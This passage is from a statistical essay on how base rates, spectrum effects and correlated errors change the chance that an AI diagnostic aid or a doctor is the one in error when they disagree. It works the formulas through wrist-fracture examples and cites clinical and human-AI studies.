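Putting a new base rate into the formulas assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Klontzas and colleagues describe both as independent of prevalence, the medical term for the base rate. The calculations don't depend on prevalence, because sensitivity uses only cases where the condition is present and specificity only cases where it is absent. But the condition may be easier to recognise in some cases than in others, and a population where it is rare may have a different mix of easy and hard cases, which could change the sensitivity.

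Doctors call this the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains it with conditions such as diabetes, which doctors define by a cut-off on a continuous scale. A blood-sugar measurement always has some error, and the error is most likely to change the diagnosis for people whose true level is near the cut-off. If a whole population's blood sugar is lower, fewer people have diabetes, and more of those who do are only just above the cut-off. The test misses a larger share of people with diabetes, so its sensitivity falls. Healthy people are further below the cut-off on average, so its specificity rises.

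A study that recruits clearly sick and clearly healthy people can overstate a test's sensitivity and specificity. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor considering a test for bacterial infection. One study compared infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. Another tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. In a practice where 10% of patients have an infection, the first pair implies that 78% of positive results are correct, while the second implies 50%. Using the right base rate does not correct the error in the first pair.

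The error also affects estimates of who is wrong in a disagreement. Suppose a doctor with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 disagreed with an aid's alarm. At a base rate of 10%, the probability that the aid was wrong would be 0.57 if it had the first study's figures and 0.83 if it had the second's.

The same problem can affect AI aids. In the esophagus competition, every team's program recognised the more advanced neoplasia among the example images, but most did poorly on the subtle early cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* warns that developers' own test sets may contain more obvious disease, or better images, than routine screening does. The futures detector's sensitivity was 90% for Federal Reserve announcements but only about two thirds for the jobs and inflation reports. To make their accurate prediction for the third set of dates,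 Huang and colleagues used both the base rate and the sensitivity measured on those dates.

How much sensitivity and specificity shift with prevalence varies from test to test. In *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013) examined 23 meta-analyses and found a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in eight. Specificity tended to be lower where disease was more common, but sensitivity showed no consistent pattern. Because the cause of the variation is often hard to identify, they advise clinicians to choose accuracy studies in which the disease was about as common as it is among their own patients.

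A person's error rates can change even when the cases are identical. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. They also raised more false alarms in that session, 27% compared with 20%, though that difference could be chance. The radiologists knew the later session was a study, so the base rate may not explain the whole change.

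*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in laboratory experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. As cancerous cells became rarer, the students missed more of them and raised fewer false alarms. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of those on average, even though they had been told the proportion beforehand. An AI with a fixed threshold for flagging an image doesn't become less likely to flag one after a long run of normal images.

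When an AI alone says yes, the human's "no" multiplies the odds that the AI is wrong by t_H / (1 − s_H). For the radiologists reading mammograms, that was 0.73 / 0.12, or 6.1, in the study session and 0.80 / 0.30, or 2.7, in normal work. Their "no" was therefore less than half as strong as evidence against the AI in normal work, which is where they would use one. If the aid were as good as the one for wrists and the base rate were 1%, one in 48 of its lone alarms would be a real cancer using the study figures, and one in 22 using the figures from normal work.

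## Correcting for errors the two parties share

The formulas so far assume that the doctor and the aid err independently. But some wrists may be hard for both, for example because a hairline crack barely shows on the X-ray. The aid still gets 100 wrists in 1,000 wrong, and the doctor still gets 200 wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 20 wrists. Suppose the later scans show 56 instead.

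The doctor and the aid are both wrong on 56 wrists, so the aid alone is wrong on 100 − 56 = 44 and the doctor alone is wrong on 200 − 56 = 144. They now disagree on 188 wrists instead of 260, and the aid is wrong on 23% of those instead of 31%. They agree on the other 812, and the aid is wrong on 7% of those instead of 3%.

### Adding the covariance to the formula

The covariance of the two errors (c) is the share of cases in which both parties are wrong, minus the share that independence would produce:

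c = P(both wrong) − (1 − a)(1 − h)

For the wrists, this is 0.056 − 0.020 = 0.036. Each party's total errors stay the same, so every extra shared error removes one error that only the AI makes and one that only the human makes. The shares of the four outcomes must still add up to one, so the share of cases in which both are right also rises by c.

| Outcome | Share of cases | Per 1,000 wrists, c = 0.036 |
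|---|---|---|
| Both right | ah + c | 756 |
| Only the AI wrong | h(1 − a) − c | 44 |
| Only the human wrong | a(1 − h) − c | 144 |
| Both wrong | (1 − a)(1 − h) + c | 56 |

The two middle rows are the disagreements. Dividing the AI's row by their total gives

P(AI wrong given disagreement) = [h(1 − a) − c] / [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h) − 2c]

When c = 0, this is the earlier formula for independent errors. The covariance is related to the error correlation (ρ), introduced earlier, by

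c = ρ√[a(1 − a)h(1 − h)]

For the doctor and the aid, the square root is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so a covariance of 0.036 corresponds to an error correlation of 0.3. In the next table, their accuracies stay at 0.80 and 0.90 and only the correlation changes.

| Error correlation | Disagreements per 1,000 | AI wrong, given disagreement | AI wrong, given agreement | Likelihood ratio of a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
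| 0 | 260 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 188 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 140 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 1.5 |
| 0.5625 | 125 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.667 | 100 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the doctor disagrees with 44 of the aid's 100 wrong answers and 144 of its 900 right ones, so the likelihood ratio is 44% divided by 16%, or 2.75. Shared errors make the ratio depend on the aid's accuracy and the correlation, as well as on the doctor's accuracy. In the last row, the doctor makes all of the aid's errors, so the doctor is wrong in every disagreement.

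Correlations like those in the middle rows do occur. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) asked people and AI models 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the group's. The error correlation was 0.41 between these groups and the models, and 0.60 between two AI models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

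The error correlation can also change while the accuracies barely change. In another condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, before they answered. Their accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 62.5% without help. But their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, and rose by 7.3 points on questions that Sonnet got right. These figures imply that the error correlation rose from about 0.4 to about 0.6. Among questions that only one side got right, Sonnet was wrong on 45% when people had no help and 40% when they did. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison is observational, so the assistance may not explain the whole change. Still, a doctor's opinion after seeing an aid's output may have a different error correlation with the aid than the doctor's first answer had, even if it is just as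 accurate.

### Which party the shared errors count against

In every row of the table for the doctor and the aid, the doctor is wrong in exactly 100 more disagreements than the aid: 180 against 80, 144 against 44, and so on down to 100 against 0. Subtracting one disagreement term from the other shows why:

[a(1 − h) − c] − [h(1 − a) − c] = a − h

The covariance cancels, so the gap always equals the difference between the two accuracies. Shared errors reduce the number of disagreements but leave this gap alone, and it therefore makes up a larger part of what remains. Writing d for the disagreement rate, the formula becomes

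P(AI wrong given disagreement) = 1/2 − (a − h) / 2d

With d = 0.188, this is 0.5 − 0.1/0.376, or 0.23 again. A positive error correlation makes d smaller, which moves the probability that the AI is wrong further from one half. That probability falls if the AI is more accurate and rises if the human is more accurate, because a − h is then negative.

If the accuracies were reversed, with the aid right 80% of the time and the doctor 90%, an error correlation of 0.3 would raise the probability that the aid is wrong from 0.69 to 0.77. If both were right 90% of the time, that probability would be 0.50 at any correlation, because each would be wrong equally often when they disagreed.

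When the original doctor and aid share errors, a disagreement raises the probability that the aid is wrong by less, but makes it easier to tell which of the two is wrong. At a correlation of 0.3, a disagreement raises the aid's probability of error from 0.10 to 0.23, compared with 0.31 if their errors were independent. Because 0.23 is further from 0.50 than 0.31 is, we can be more confident that the doctor is the one in error. This is the case in 77% of disagreements, compared with 69% under independence.

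If the human is more accurate than the aid, correcting for shared errors makes a disagreement more informative. In the reversed example, the aid's probability of error was 0.20 before the disagreement. Afterwards it is 0.69 without the correction and 0.77 with it, so the correction moves it further from both 0.20 and 0.50. The likelihood ratio rises from 9 to about 13. If the two are equally accurate, the correction doesn't change the ratio, because the probability after a disagreement is one half whatever the correlation between their errors.

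Three of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues collected have nearly the same error correlation but different gaps in accuracy. In one, medical professionals classified heartbeat patterns on electrocardiograms (ECGs). In another, clinicians looked for inflammation in video from a swallowed capsule camera. The third is the colorectal endoscopy study described earlier. The last two columns show how often the AI would be wrong in a disagreement if the errors were independent, and how often it actually was.

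| Study | AI's accuracy | Human's accuracy | Error correlation | AI wrong, if independent | AI wrong, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Capsule endoscopy | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The direction of each change follows from the algebra, so the counts are needed only to find its size. However large the correction, it cannot change which party is more likely to be wrong. The ECG and capsule studies used simulated AIs, whose errors may overlap with people's more or less than a real AI's would.

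Shared errors also make disagreements a less efficient way to find the aid's mistakes. Suppose the hospital orders the better scan whenever the doctor and the aid disagree. With independent errors, 260 scans would reveal 80 of the aid's 100 errors, or one for every 3.3 scans. At a correlation of 0.5, 140 scans would reveal only 20, or one for every seven. The doctor and the aid would agree on the wrists with the other 80 errors.

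### Why agreement is always less reassuring

After an agreement, the corresponding probability is

P(AI wrong given agreement) = [(1 − a)(1 − h) + c] / [(1 − a)(1 − h) + ah + 2c]

Here too the covariance cancels, so the share of cases in which both are right exceeds the share in which both are wrong by a + h − 1, which is 0.70 for the doctor and the aid. Shared errors add equally to both shares, so this fixed lead becomes a smaller part of all agreements, and the probability that an agreed answer is wrong rises towards one half. This holds whichever party is more accurate, provided the two accuracies add up to more than one, which they do when both parties do better than chance.

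A person who overlooks this treats two overlapping sources as independent evidence, an error economists call correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies a decision maker who knows how reliable each source is but wrongly assumes that they are independent, and so gives their agreement too much weight. The paper separates two problems. The overlap itself reduces what the AI's information can add, and the decision maker then counts the overlapping part twice.

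Suppose the error correlation for the wrists is 0.5 and the doctor assumes it is zero. The doctor and the aid agree on 860 of every 1,000 wrists. The doctor would expect about 23 of those shared answers to be wrong, but 80 are. The doctor would also think the aid was wrong in 31% of disagreements, when the true figure is 14%. So the doctor trusts the aid too much after an agreement and too little after a disagreement.

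### The break-even error correlation

At a correlation of 0.5625, the aid's probability of error is 0.10 after a disagreement, 0.10 after an agreement and 0.10 before either. This is the break-even error correlation (ρ\*), the value at which a disagreement leaves the AI's probability of error unchanged. It occurs when the human disagrees with the AI equally often whether the AI is right or wrong:

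[h(1 − a) − c] / (1 − a) = [a(1 − h) − c] / a

Carrying out the divisions gives

h − c/(1 − a) = (1 − h) − c/a

Collecting the terms with c on one side,

2h − 1 = c(2a − 1) / [a(1 − a)]

so the break-even covariance is (2h − 1)a(1 − a)/(2a − 1). Dividing it by √[a(1 − a)h(1 − h)] turns it into a correlation:

ρ\* = g(h) / g(a), where g(x) = (2x − 1) / √[x(1 − x)]

For the doctor, g(0.80) = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. For the aid, g(0.90) = 0.8/0.3 ≈ 2.67. Their ratio is 0.5625. The function g is zero for someone who guesses and rises steeply as accuracy approaches one, so the break-even correlation falls quickly as the AI's accuracy rises above the human's.

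| AI's accuracy | Human's accuracy | Break-even correlation | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Above the break-even correlation, a disagreement makes it less likely that the AI is wrong. At a correlation of 0.6, the doctor makes 92 of the aid's 100 errors, so the two disagree on 8% of the cases the aid gets wrong. The doctor also disagrees with 108 of the aid's 900 correct answers, or 12%. Because disagreement is more common when the aid is right, it lowers the aid's probability of error from 0.10 to 0.07. Agreement raises that probability slightly, to 0.104, because the doctor also misreads nearly all the wrists that the aid misreads.

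This can happen only if the AI is more accurate than the person. If the person is at least as accurate, the AI is wrong in at least half of all disagreements. An AI that does better than chance is wrong less than half the time overall, so a disagreement raises the probability that it is wrong. The formula gives the same result, because its value in this case is at least one, which the actual correlation cannot exceed.

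The ECG study came close to its break-even point of about 0.43. The AI was wrong in 30% of all cases, 32% of disagreements and 29% of agreements, so knowing whether the clinician agreed was almost no help in predicting whether the AI was wrong. If their errors had been independent, the AI would have been wrong in 38% of disagreements and 23% of agreements. Disagreements were still quite informative about which of the two was wrong, because it was the clinician in about two thirds of them.

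Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, define error correlation in the same way and also derive a critical value, ρ\*, but for a different question. In their model, once the correlation reaches that value, no rule that combines the two parties' answers and confidence can beat the more accurate party working alone.

### When the error correlation is unknown

A hospital may know how accurate the doctor and the aid are without knowing how many errors they share. The accuracies still limit that number, because none of the four outcomes can have a negative share. The doctor and the aid can both be wrong on at most 100 wrists, since the aid makes only 100 errors. If they share all 100, then all 100 disagreements are the doctor's mistakes, and the probability that the aid is wrong when they disagree is 0.

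At the other extreme, they are never wrong on the same wrist. They then disagree on all 100 of the aid's errors and all 200 of the doctor's, and the aid is wrong in 100 of 300 disagreements, or 0.33. So with no information about shared errors, the probability lies anywhere from 0 to 0.33. In general, when the AI is more accurate, the range runs from 0 to

(1 − a) / [(1 − a) + (1 − h)]

When the human is more accurate, the range runs from this value to 1. For an aid that is right 80% of the time and a doctor who is right 90% of the time, the range is 0.67 to 1.

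The upper limit of 0.33 for the wrists requires an error correlation of about −0.17, which means that each party is less likely than usual to err when the other does. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) notes that much of the literature on diagnostic tests considers only positive dependence, but argues that negative dependence is also plausible, as when two tests detect different subgroups of patients with the same condition. The same pattern might appear if an aid was good at finding breaks in one bone and a doctor was good at finding them in another. Ruling out a negative correlation would lower the upper limit to 0.31.

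How much this uncertainty matters depends on what the doctor has to decide. A doctor who has to choose between the two answers doesn't need to know the correlation, because the aid is more likely to be right at every correlation in the range. But the correlation matters to a doctor deciding whether to order the better scan, because it determines how often a scan after a disagreement would reveal an error by the aid, which could be anywhere from never to one time in three.

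Borrowing a correlation from a different pair is also risky. An aid that is right 99% of the time and a doctor who is right 80% of the time cannot have an error correlation above 0.20, so a value of 0.3 measured elsewhere would be impossible for them. In *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests*, Hudak, Welton and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using odds ratios, which have no upper limit. In the example with 56 shared errors, the odds that the doctor is wrong are 56 to 44 when the aid is wrong and 144 to 756 when it is right. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 6.7. If the same odds ratio held for the 99% aid, the error correlation would be about 0.11. Only data can show whether it would hold, and Hudak and colleagues let the odds ratio vary from one study to another.

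### Separate covariances for each direction of disagreement

Medical statisticians have long studied the same problem with two diagnostic tests in place of a doctor and an aid. Two tests are conditionally dependent if their results are related even among patients who all have the disease, or among patients who are all free of it. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, credit Vacek with introducing the covariance approach to modeling this dependence in 1985. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, apply it to a parasitic infection. A stool examination detects the parasite more easily in severe cases, and if severity also affects a second test, the two will tend to miss the same mild cases.

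This approach uses one covariance for present cases (c₁) and another for absent cases (c₀). Two parties might miss the same fractures without sharing any false alarms, or the reverse. With *s* for sensitivity, *t* for specificity, π for the base rate and subscripts A and H for the AI and the human, the earlier formulas for the two directions of disagreement become

P(AI wrong, given AI yes and human no) = (1 − π)[(1 − t_A)t_H − c₀] / {(1 − π)[(1 − t_A)t_H − c₀] + π[s_A(1 − s_H) − c₁]}

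P(AI wrong, given human yes and AI no) = π[s_H(1 − s_A) − c₁] / {π[s_H(1 − s_A) − c₁] + (1 − π)[(1 − t_H)t_A − c₀]}

The covariances convert to correlations as before, with the two sensitivities or the two specificities instead of the accuracies. The next table applies the formulas to the emergency department described earlier, where 30% of wrists have a fracture. The aid has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.93, and the doctor has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95.

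| Error correlation, broken wrists | Error correlation, intact wrists | AI wrong when only the AI says "fracture" | AI wrong when only the doctor says "fracture" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

If the doctor and the aid tend to miss the same fractures, there are fewer fractures that only one of them finds, so a lone alarm from either is less likely to be real. If they tend to raise the same false alarms, there are fewer lone false alarms, so a lone alarm is more likely to be real. Whoever did not raise the alarm is more likely to be right in the third row, and whoever raised it is more likely to be right in the fourth.

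The rule that blame shifts towards the less accurate party holds only as an average over both directions of disagreement. Across all disagreements, the aid is wrong 45% of the time in the first row and 43% in both the third and the fourth. The change is small because large changes in opposite directions mostly cancel, so a single overall error correlation can mislead a doctor who knows who said "fracture".

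When a condition is rare, shared false alarms matter most in cases where both parties report it. Among 10,000 of the arthritis patients, an error correlation of 0.3 in both groups would raise the number for whom the doctor and the aid both report a fracture from 107 to about 275. The share of those reports that are false would rise from a third to 73%. The alarms raised only by the aid would hardly change, with 97% of them false in either case.

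Fanshawe and colleagues give a real example in which 1,309 patients took the same stool test for hidden blood twice. Of the 1,299 patients without colorectal cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the errors had been independent, about 11 of them would have tested positive both times, but 63 did. The test also picked up eight of the ten cancers both times. Anyone assuming independence would have expected about 40% of patients with two positive results to have cancer, but only 8 of 71 (11%) did. The error correlation was 0.67 among patients with cancer, though there were only ten of them, and 0.48 among those without. Two runs of the same test probably share more errors than a doctor and an aid would.

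Ignoring dependence does not always do so much damage. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated a hidden factor that influenced two tests and found that the resulting bias was generally small, even when the factor had a moderate effect. But Hudak and colleagues found biased estimates for tests used in combination when the dependence was substantial. In *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (2000), Stryhn, Lind and colleagues describe one consequence for a vet who counts an animal as infected if either of two tests is positive. If the tests tend to miss the same infected animals, the second test finds fewer extra cases than it would if their errors were independent.

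The overall covariance used earlier combines c₁ and c₀ with a third term:

c = πc₁ + (1 − π)c₀ + π(1 − π)(t_A − s_A)(t_H − s_H)

The last term is the effect, mentioned earlier, of pooling present and absent cases, and it can be nonzero even when c₁ and c₀ are both zero. Suppose two parties each miss 30% of fractures and wrongly flag 5% of intact wrists, and their errors are independent among fractured wrists and among intact ones. At a base rate of 30%, their overall error correlation is still 0.12. If one party were prone to misses and the other to false alarms, the correlation would be negative. In *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) points out that an earlier method for grading AI classifiers without an answer key made a mistake of this kind by multiplying two classifiers' overall error rates to predict how often both would be wrong.

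When c₁ and c₀ are unknown, Fanshawe and colleagues recommend checking how much the results change across the values that the sensitivities and specificities allow. Dendukuri and Joseph show that, for cases where the condition is present, c₁ can be no lower than −(1 − s_A)(1 − s_H) and no higher than the smaller sensitivity minus the product of the two sensitivities. The limits for c₀ use the specificities in the same way. In the emergency department, these limits put the probability that the aid is wrong between 0.19 and 0.62 when only the aid flags a fracture. When only the doctor flags one, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because the aid might find every fracture that the doctor finds, or it might raise every false alarm that the doctor raises. Among the arthritis patients, the low base rate narrows the range for the aid's lone alarms to between 0.91 and 0.99, but the doctor's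 lone alarms could still be all real or all false.

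## Why people and AI systems err on the same cases, and what confidence adds

The error correlation is one number for all cases, but a doctor and an aid can make the same errors for several reasons. Some wrist images are hard for everyone to read. The doctor and the aid may rely on the same features of the image, or the aid may have learned from doctors' labels. The doctor may also have seen the aid's answer before deciding. Knowing the cause can change the estimate of who is wrong, because each cause affects a disagreement differently.

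### Hard cases

Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 wrists are easy and 200 are hard, and that the aid's errors and the doctor's are independent within each group. The aid is right on 97% of the easy wrists and 62% of the hard ones, and the doctor is right on 87% and 52%. Their overall accuracies are still 0.90 and 0.80.

| | Easy wrists | Hard wrists | All wrists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of wrists | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
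| Disagreements | 122 | 99 | 221 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 36 | 40 |
| AI wrong, before any comparison | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| AI wrong, given disagreement | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| AI wrong, given agreement | 0.005 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The person and the AI are both wrong on 40 wrists, compared with the 20 expected if their errors were independent across all wrists, which gives an error correlation of 0.16. This correlation comes entirely from the hard wrists. Hard wrists also account for 99 of the 221 disagreements, so a disagreement raises the chance that a wrist is hard from 0.20 to 0.45.

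A doctor who can tell that a wrist is hard, perhaps because the image is blurred, should use 0.40 as the probability that the aid is wrong after a disagreement, instead of the average of 0.27. The disagreement raises that probability only slightly, from 0.38, because the doctor is close to guessing on hard wrists. Agreement isn't very reassuring either, since 36% of the agreed answers on hard wrists are wrong. A hospital that can recognise hard wrists therefore has a good reason to order the better scan for them whether or not the doctor and the aid agree.

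The covariance arises the same way it does when present and absent cases are pooled. Here it is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.0196, where each 0.35 is one party's gap in accuracy between easy and hard wrists. If the aid were equally accurate on both groups, its gap and the covariance would both be zero. Difficulty produces shared errors only when the same cases are hard for both parties.

People and AI systems may not always find the same cases hard. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave 82 difficult hormone-disorder cases to doctors and to an AI system called PULSE. Each step towards rarer diseases cut the junior specialists' odds of a correct diagnosis by about 31%. PULSE's decline of about 22% per step was not statistically significant, so the researchers describe its accuracy as relatively stable.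 But with only 82 cases, the test could not distinguish a decline as steep as the doctors' from no decline. PULSE also wrote longer outputs for the cases that participants most often got wrong, and the specialists spent longer on those cases too, which suggests that at least some of the difficulty was shared.

Difficulty alone can explain only a limited amount of error correlation. If the doctor is right at least half the time at every level of difficulty, and nothing else links the errors, the doctor will share at most half of the aid's 100 errors, and their error correlation will be at most 0.25. In the colorectal endoscopy study collected by Campagner and colleagues, the AI was also wrong in 1,371 of the endoscopists' 2,449 errors, or 56%, which exceeds the equivalent limit of half. Some of the clips probably misled both the endoscopists and the AI.

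### Shared evidence

Evidence that both parties use can mislead them both, as in the cue model of Kong and colleagues described earlier. A shadow that looks like a crack could mislead both the doctor and the aid, even on a wrist that is not difficult for either to read.

Hong, Lamberson and Page (2021), in *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles*, expect such overlap to grow. They argue informally that as AI systems receive more of the information people use, the systems' predictions will become both more accurate and more correlated with people's, which they call the accuracy-correlation effect. People can counteract it by using "thick data", the detailed and often narrative information that a large dataset leaves out. For example, a doctor who presses on the wrist and asks how the patient fell has evidence that an aid reading only the X-ray lacks. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may come to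 seek out such information deliberately because it complements what the algorithm has.

People and language models can also fail on the same small changes in wording. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested both on short everyday problems in which changing one word changes the correct answer. Both usually answered correctly when a bowl of soup would get warmer, but did worse when the soup was on a table and would get colder. This suggests that people and models react to similar patterns in the text, although the second version may simply have been harder.

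Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, measured how far people and AI models err on the same images. They took 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as damaged goods and receipts, and made 1,200 AI-generated counterparts. They asked 136 people and four AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which images were real. Across images, the correlation between people's accuracy and a model's was 0.26 to 0.34. Between pairs of models it was 0.66 to 0.84, even though the models came from three different companies.

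Some of the overlap between people and models came from how hard the images were. Both groups caught more than 80% of the fakes from two of the six image generators. On the hardest generator, people caught 49% and the models averaged 6%. Participants' written explanations suggest that people and models also used different evidence. One fake showed burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes. A participant judged it fake because nobody would serve burnt food that way, but all four models confidently called it real, and GPT-5.1 cited natural lighting and textures.

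People and models could often correct each other because their errors overlapped only partly. On 18.8% of images, most people were right and most models were wrong, and on 10.4% the reverse was true. The models were therefore wrong in about 64% of these disagreements. On another 15.2% of images, most people and most models were wrong.

### Training on human labels

An aid can also learn people's mistakes. Suppose many doctors labelled the X-rays used to train the aid. In 100 of every 1,000 wrists, a crack looks so much like a normal growth line that every doctor calls the bone intact. Each doctor also makes careless slips on another 100 wrists, but these wrists differ from doctor to doctor. The aid would learn to call the misleading cracks intact, because those labels are consistently wrong, but it would not learn the slips, because most labels on similar wrists are correct.

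This aid would be right 90% of the time and each doctor 80%, but each doctor would also make every error the aid makes. This is the extreme case from the earlier table, with an error correlation of 0.667, and the doctor would be wrong in all 100 disagreements. The doctors who trained the aid could therefore never catch its mistakes by disagreeing with it. Labels from the better scan would avoid this, provided the scan showed the cracks that doctors miss.

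Hong and colleagues describe a hiring algorithm that Amazon abandoned. It had learned from biased human decisions in a workforce that was 60% male, with upper management that was 74% male, and it penalised applicants from women's colleges. A recruiter with the same bias would have agreed with many of its worst recommendations.

Similar training might also give different AI systems the same faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was substantially higher for more accurate models and for models with the same developer or base architecture. But the paper compares models only with one another, so it doesn't show that better models' errors are also more like people's.

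### Answering before or after seeing the AI

If the doctor sees the aid's answer before deciding, many disagreements never appear. The ones that remain are cases where the doctor resisted the aid's answer, and they may differ from the others.

If their errors are independent, the doctor and the aid disagree on 260 wrists, and the aid is wrong on 80 of them (31%). Suppose the doctor, after seeing the aid's answer, accepts it in 108 of the 180 cases where the aid is right and in 16 of the 80 where it is wrong. They now disagree on 136 wrists, and the aid is wrong on 64 of them (47%). Agreement is also less reassuring, because the cases where they agree now include 36 of the aid's errors instead of 20. If the doctor had accepted the aid's answer equally often whether it was right or wrong, there would still be fewer disagreements than before, but the aid would be wrong in the same 31% of them.

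The studies collected by Campagner and colleagues recorded each clinician's answer before and after they saw the AI's, so we can compare the disagreements at each stage.

| Study | Disagreements, first answers | AI wrong | Disagreements, final answers | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 507 | 44% | 452 | 45% |
| ECG | 256 | 32% | 174 | 41% |
| Capsule endoscopy | 931 | 43% | 699 | 48% |
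| Colorectal endoscopy | 2,572 | 58% | 1,623 | 74% |

The AI was wrong in a larger share of the final disagreements than of the first ones in all seven studies, including the three not shown, though the difference for knee MRI was tiny. In the colorectal study, seeing the AI's answer raised the endoscopists' accuracy from 77% to 80% and the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.59. Someone who used the first answers to judge a final disagreement would estimate a 58% chance that the AI was wrong, when the actual figure was 74%. The final disagreements also include a few hundred cases in which an endoscopist agreed with the AI at first and then changed their answer.

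People do not always respond so selectively. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. After seeing an AI's estimate, they moved their own towards it whether or not it was accurate, and gave it nearly as much weight as their first estimate. The effect was stronger under time pressure. Two estimates that started far apart can therefore end up close together without any new evidence about the tissue.

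The same problem arises if the AI sees the person's answer first. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published medical cases to 21 versions of eight AI models. When the models saw only the case, they listed at least three of the same possible diagnoses as an expert clinician in 65.8% of runs. When they also saw the expert's reasoning, they did so in 93.5% of runs, despite instructions to do their own analysis.

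When the models saw the expert's reasoning, the share of runs that included the correct diagnosis rose by 20.4 percentage points on average. Part of that gain probably came from the models repeating the expert's list, which always included the correct diagnosis. When the clinician's list left it out, the models included it 5.4 points less often than they did alone, and GPT-4o included it 29.8 points less often. An AI's agreement with a doctor is therefore much weaker evidence when the AI has read the doctor's notes than when it answers independently.

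The calculations in the earlier sections require the person and the AI to answer before either sees the other's answer. This may also improve decisions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared showing people an AI's advice and explanation with having a person and an AI decide separately and using a tiebreaker when they disagreed. Separate decisions were more accurate, except when people were no better than a coin flip.

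### How to weigh graded evidence

So far, each party has answered only yes or no, but the evidence behind an answer can be weak or strong. A common model represents the doctor's evidence as a number x_H and the aid's as x_A. A positive number means the evidence favors a fracture, a negative number means it favors an intact wrist, and a number farther from zero means the evidence is stronger.

The doctor's evidence is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of z_H for broken wrists and −z_H for intact ones. The aid's evidence follows the same pattern, with z_A in place of z_H. If each diagnoses a fracture whenever its evidence is positive, each is right with probability Φ(z), the area below its own z under a standard normal curve. A doctor who is right 80% of the time therefore has z_H = 0.84, and an aid that is right 90% of the time has z_A = 1.28.

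The latent correlation (r) is the correlation between x_H and x_A among wrists with the same true state. It differs from the error correlation, which is calculated only from whether each answer is right or wrong. For this doctor and this aid, a latent correlation of 0.3 produces an error correlation of only about 0.14.

To see what the doctor can add, suppose we already know the aid's evidence. The average value of the doctor's evidence is then

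- r·x_A + (z_H − r·z_A) if the wrist is broken
- r·x_A − (z_H − r·z_A) if it is intact

The further apart these averages are, the better the doctor's evidence separates broken wrists from intact ones, so its weight is proportional to z_H − r·z_A. By the same argument, the weight on the aid's evidence is proportional to z_A − r·z_H. If half the wrists are broken, Bayes' rule gives

log odds of a fracture = 2[(z_H − r·z_A)x_H + (z_A − r·z_H)x_A] / (1 − r²)

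The best combination behaves like a single party whose evidence has strength

z = √[(z_H² + z_A² − 2r·z_H·z_A) / (1 − r²)]

and its accuracy is Φ(z).

| Latent correlation | Doctor's weight, if the aid's is 1 | Accuracy of the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.937 |
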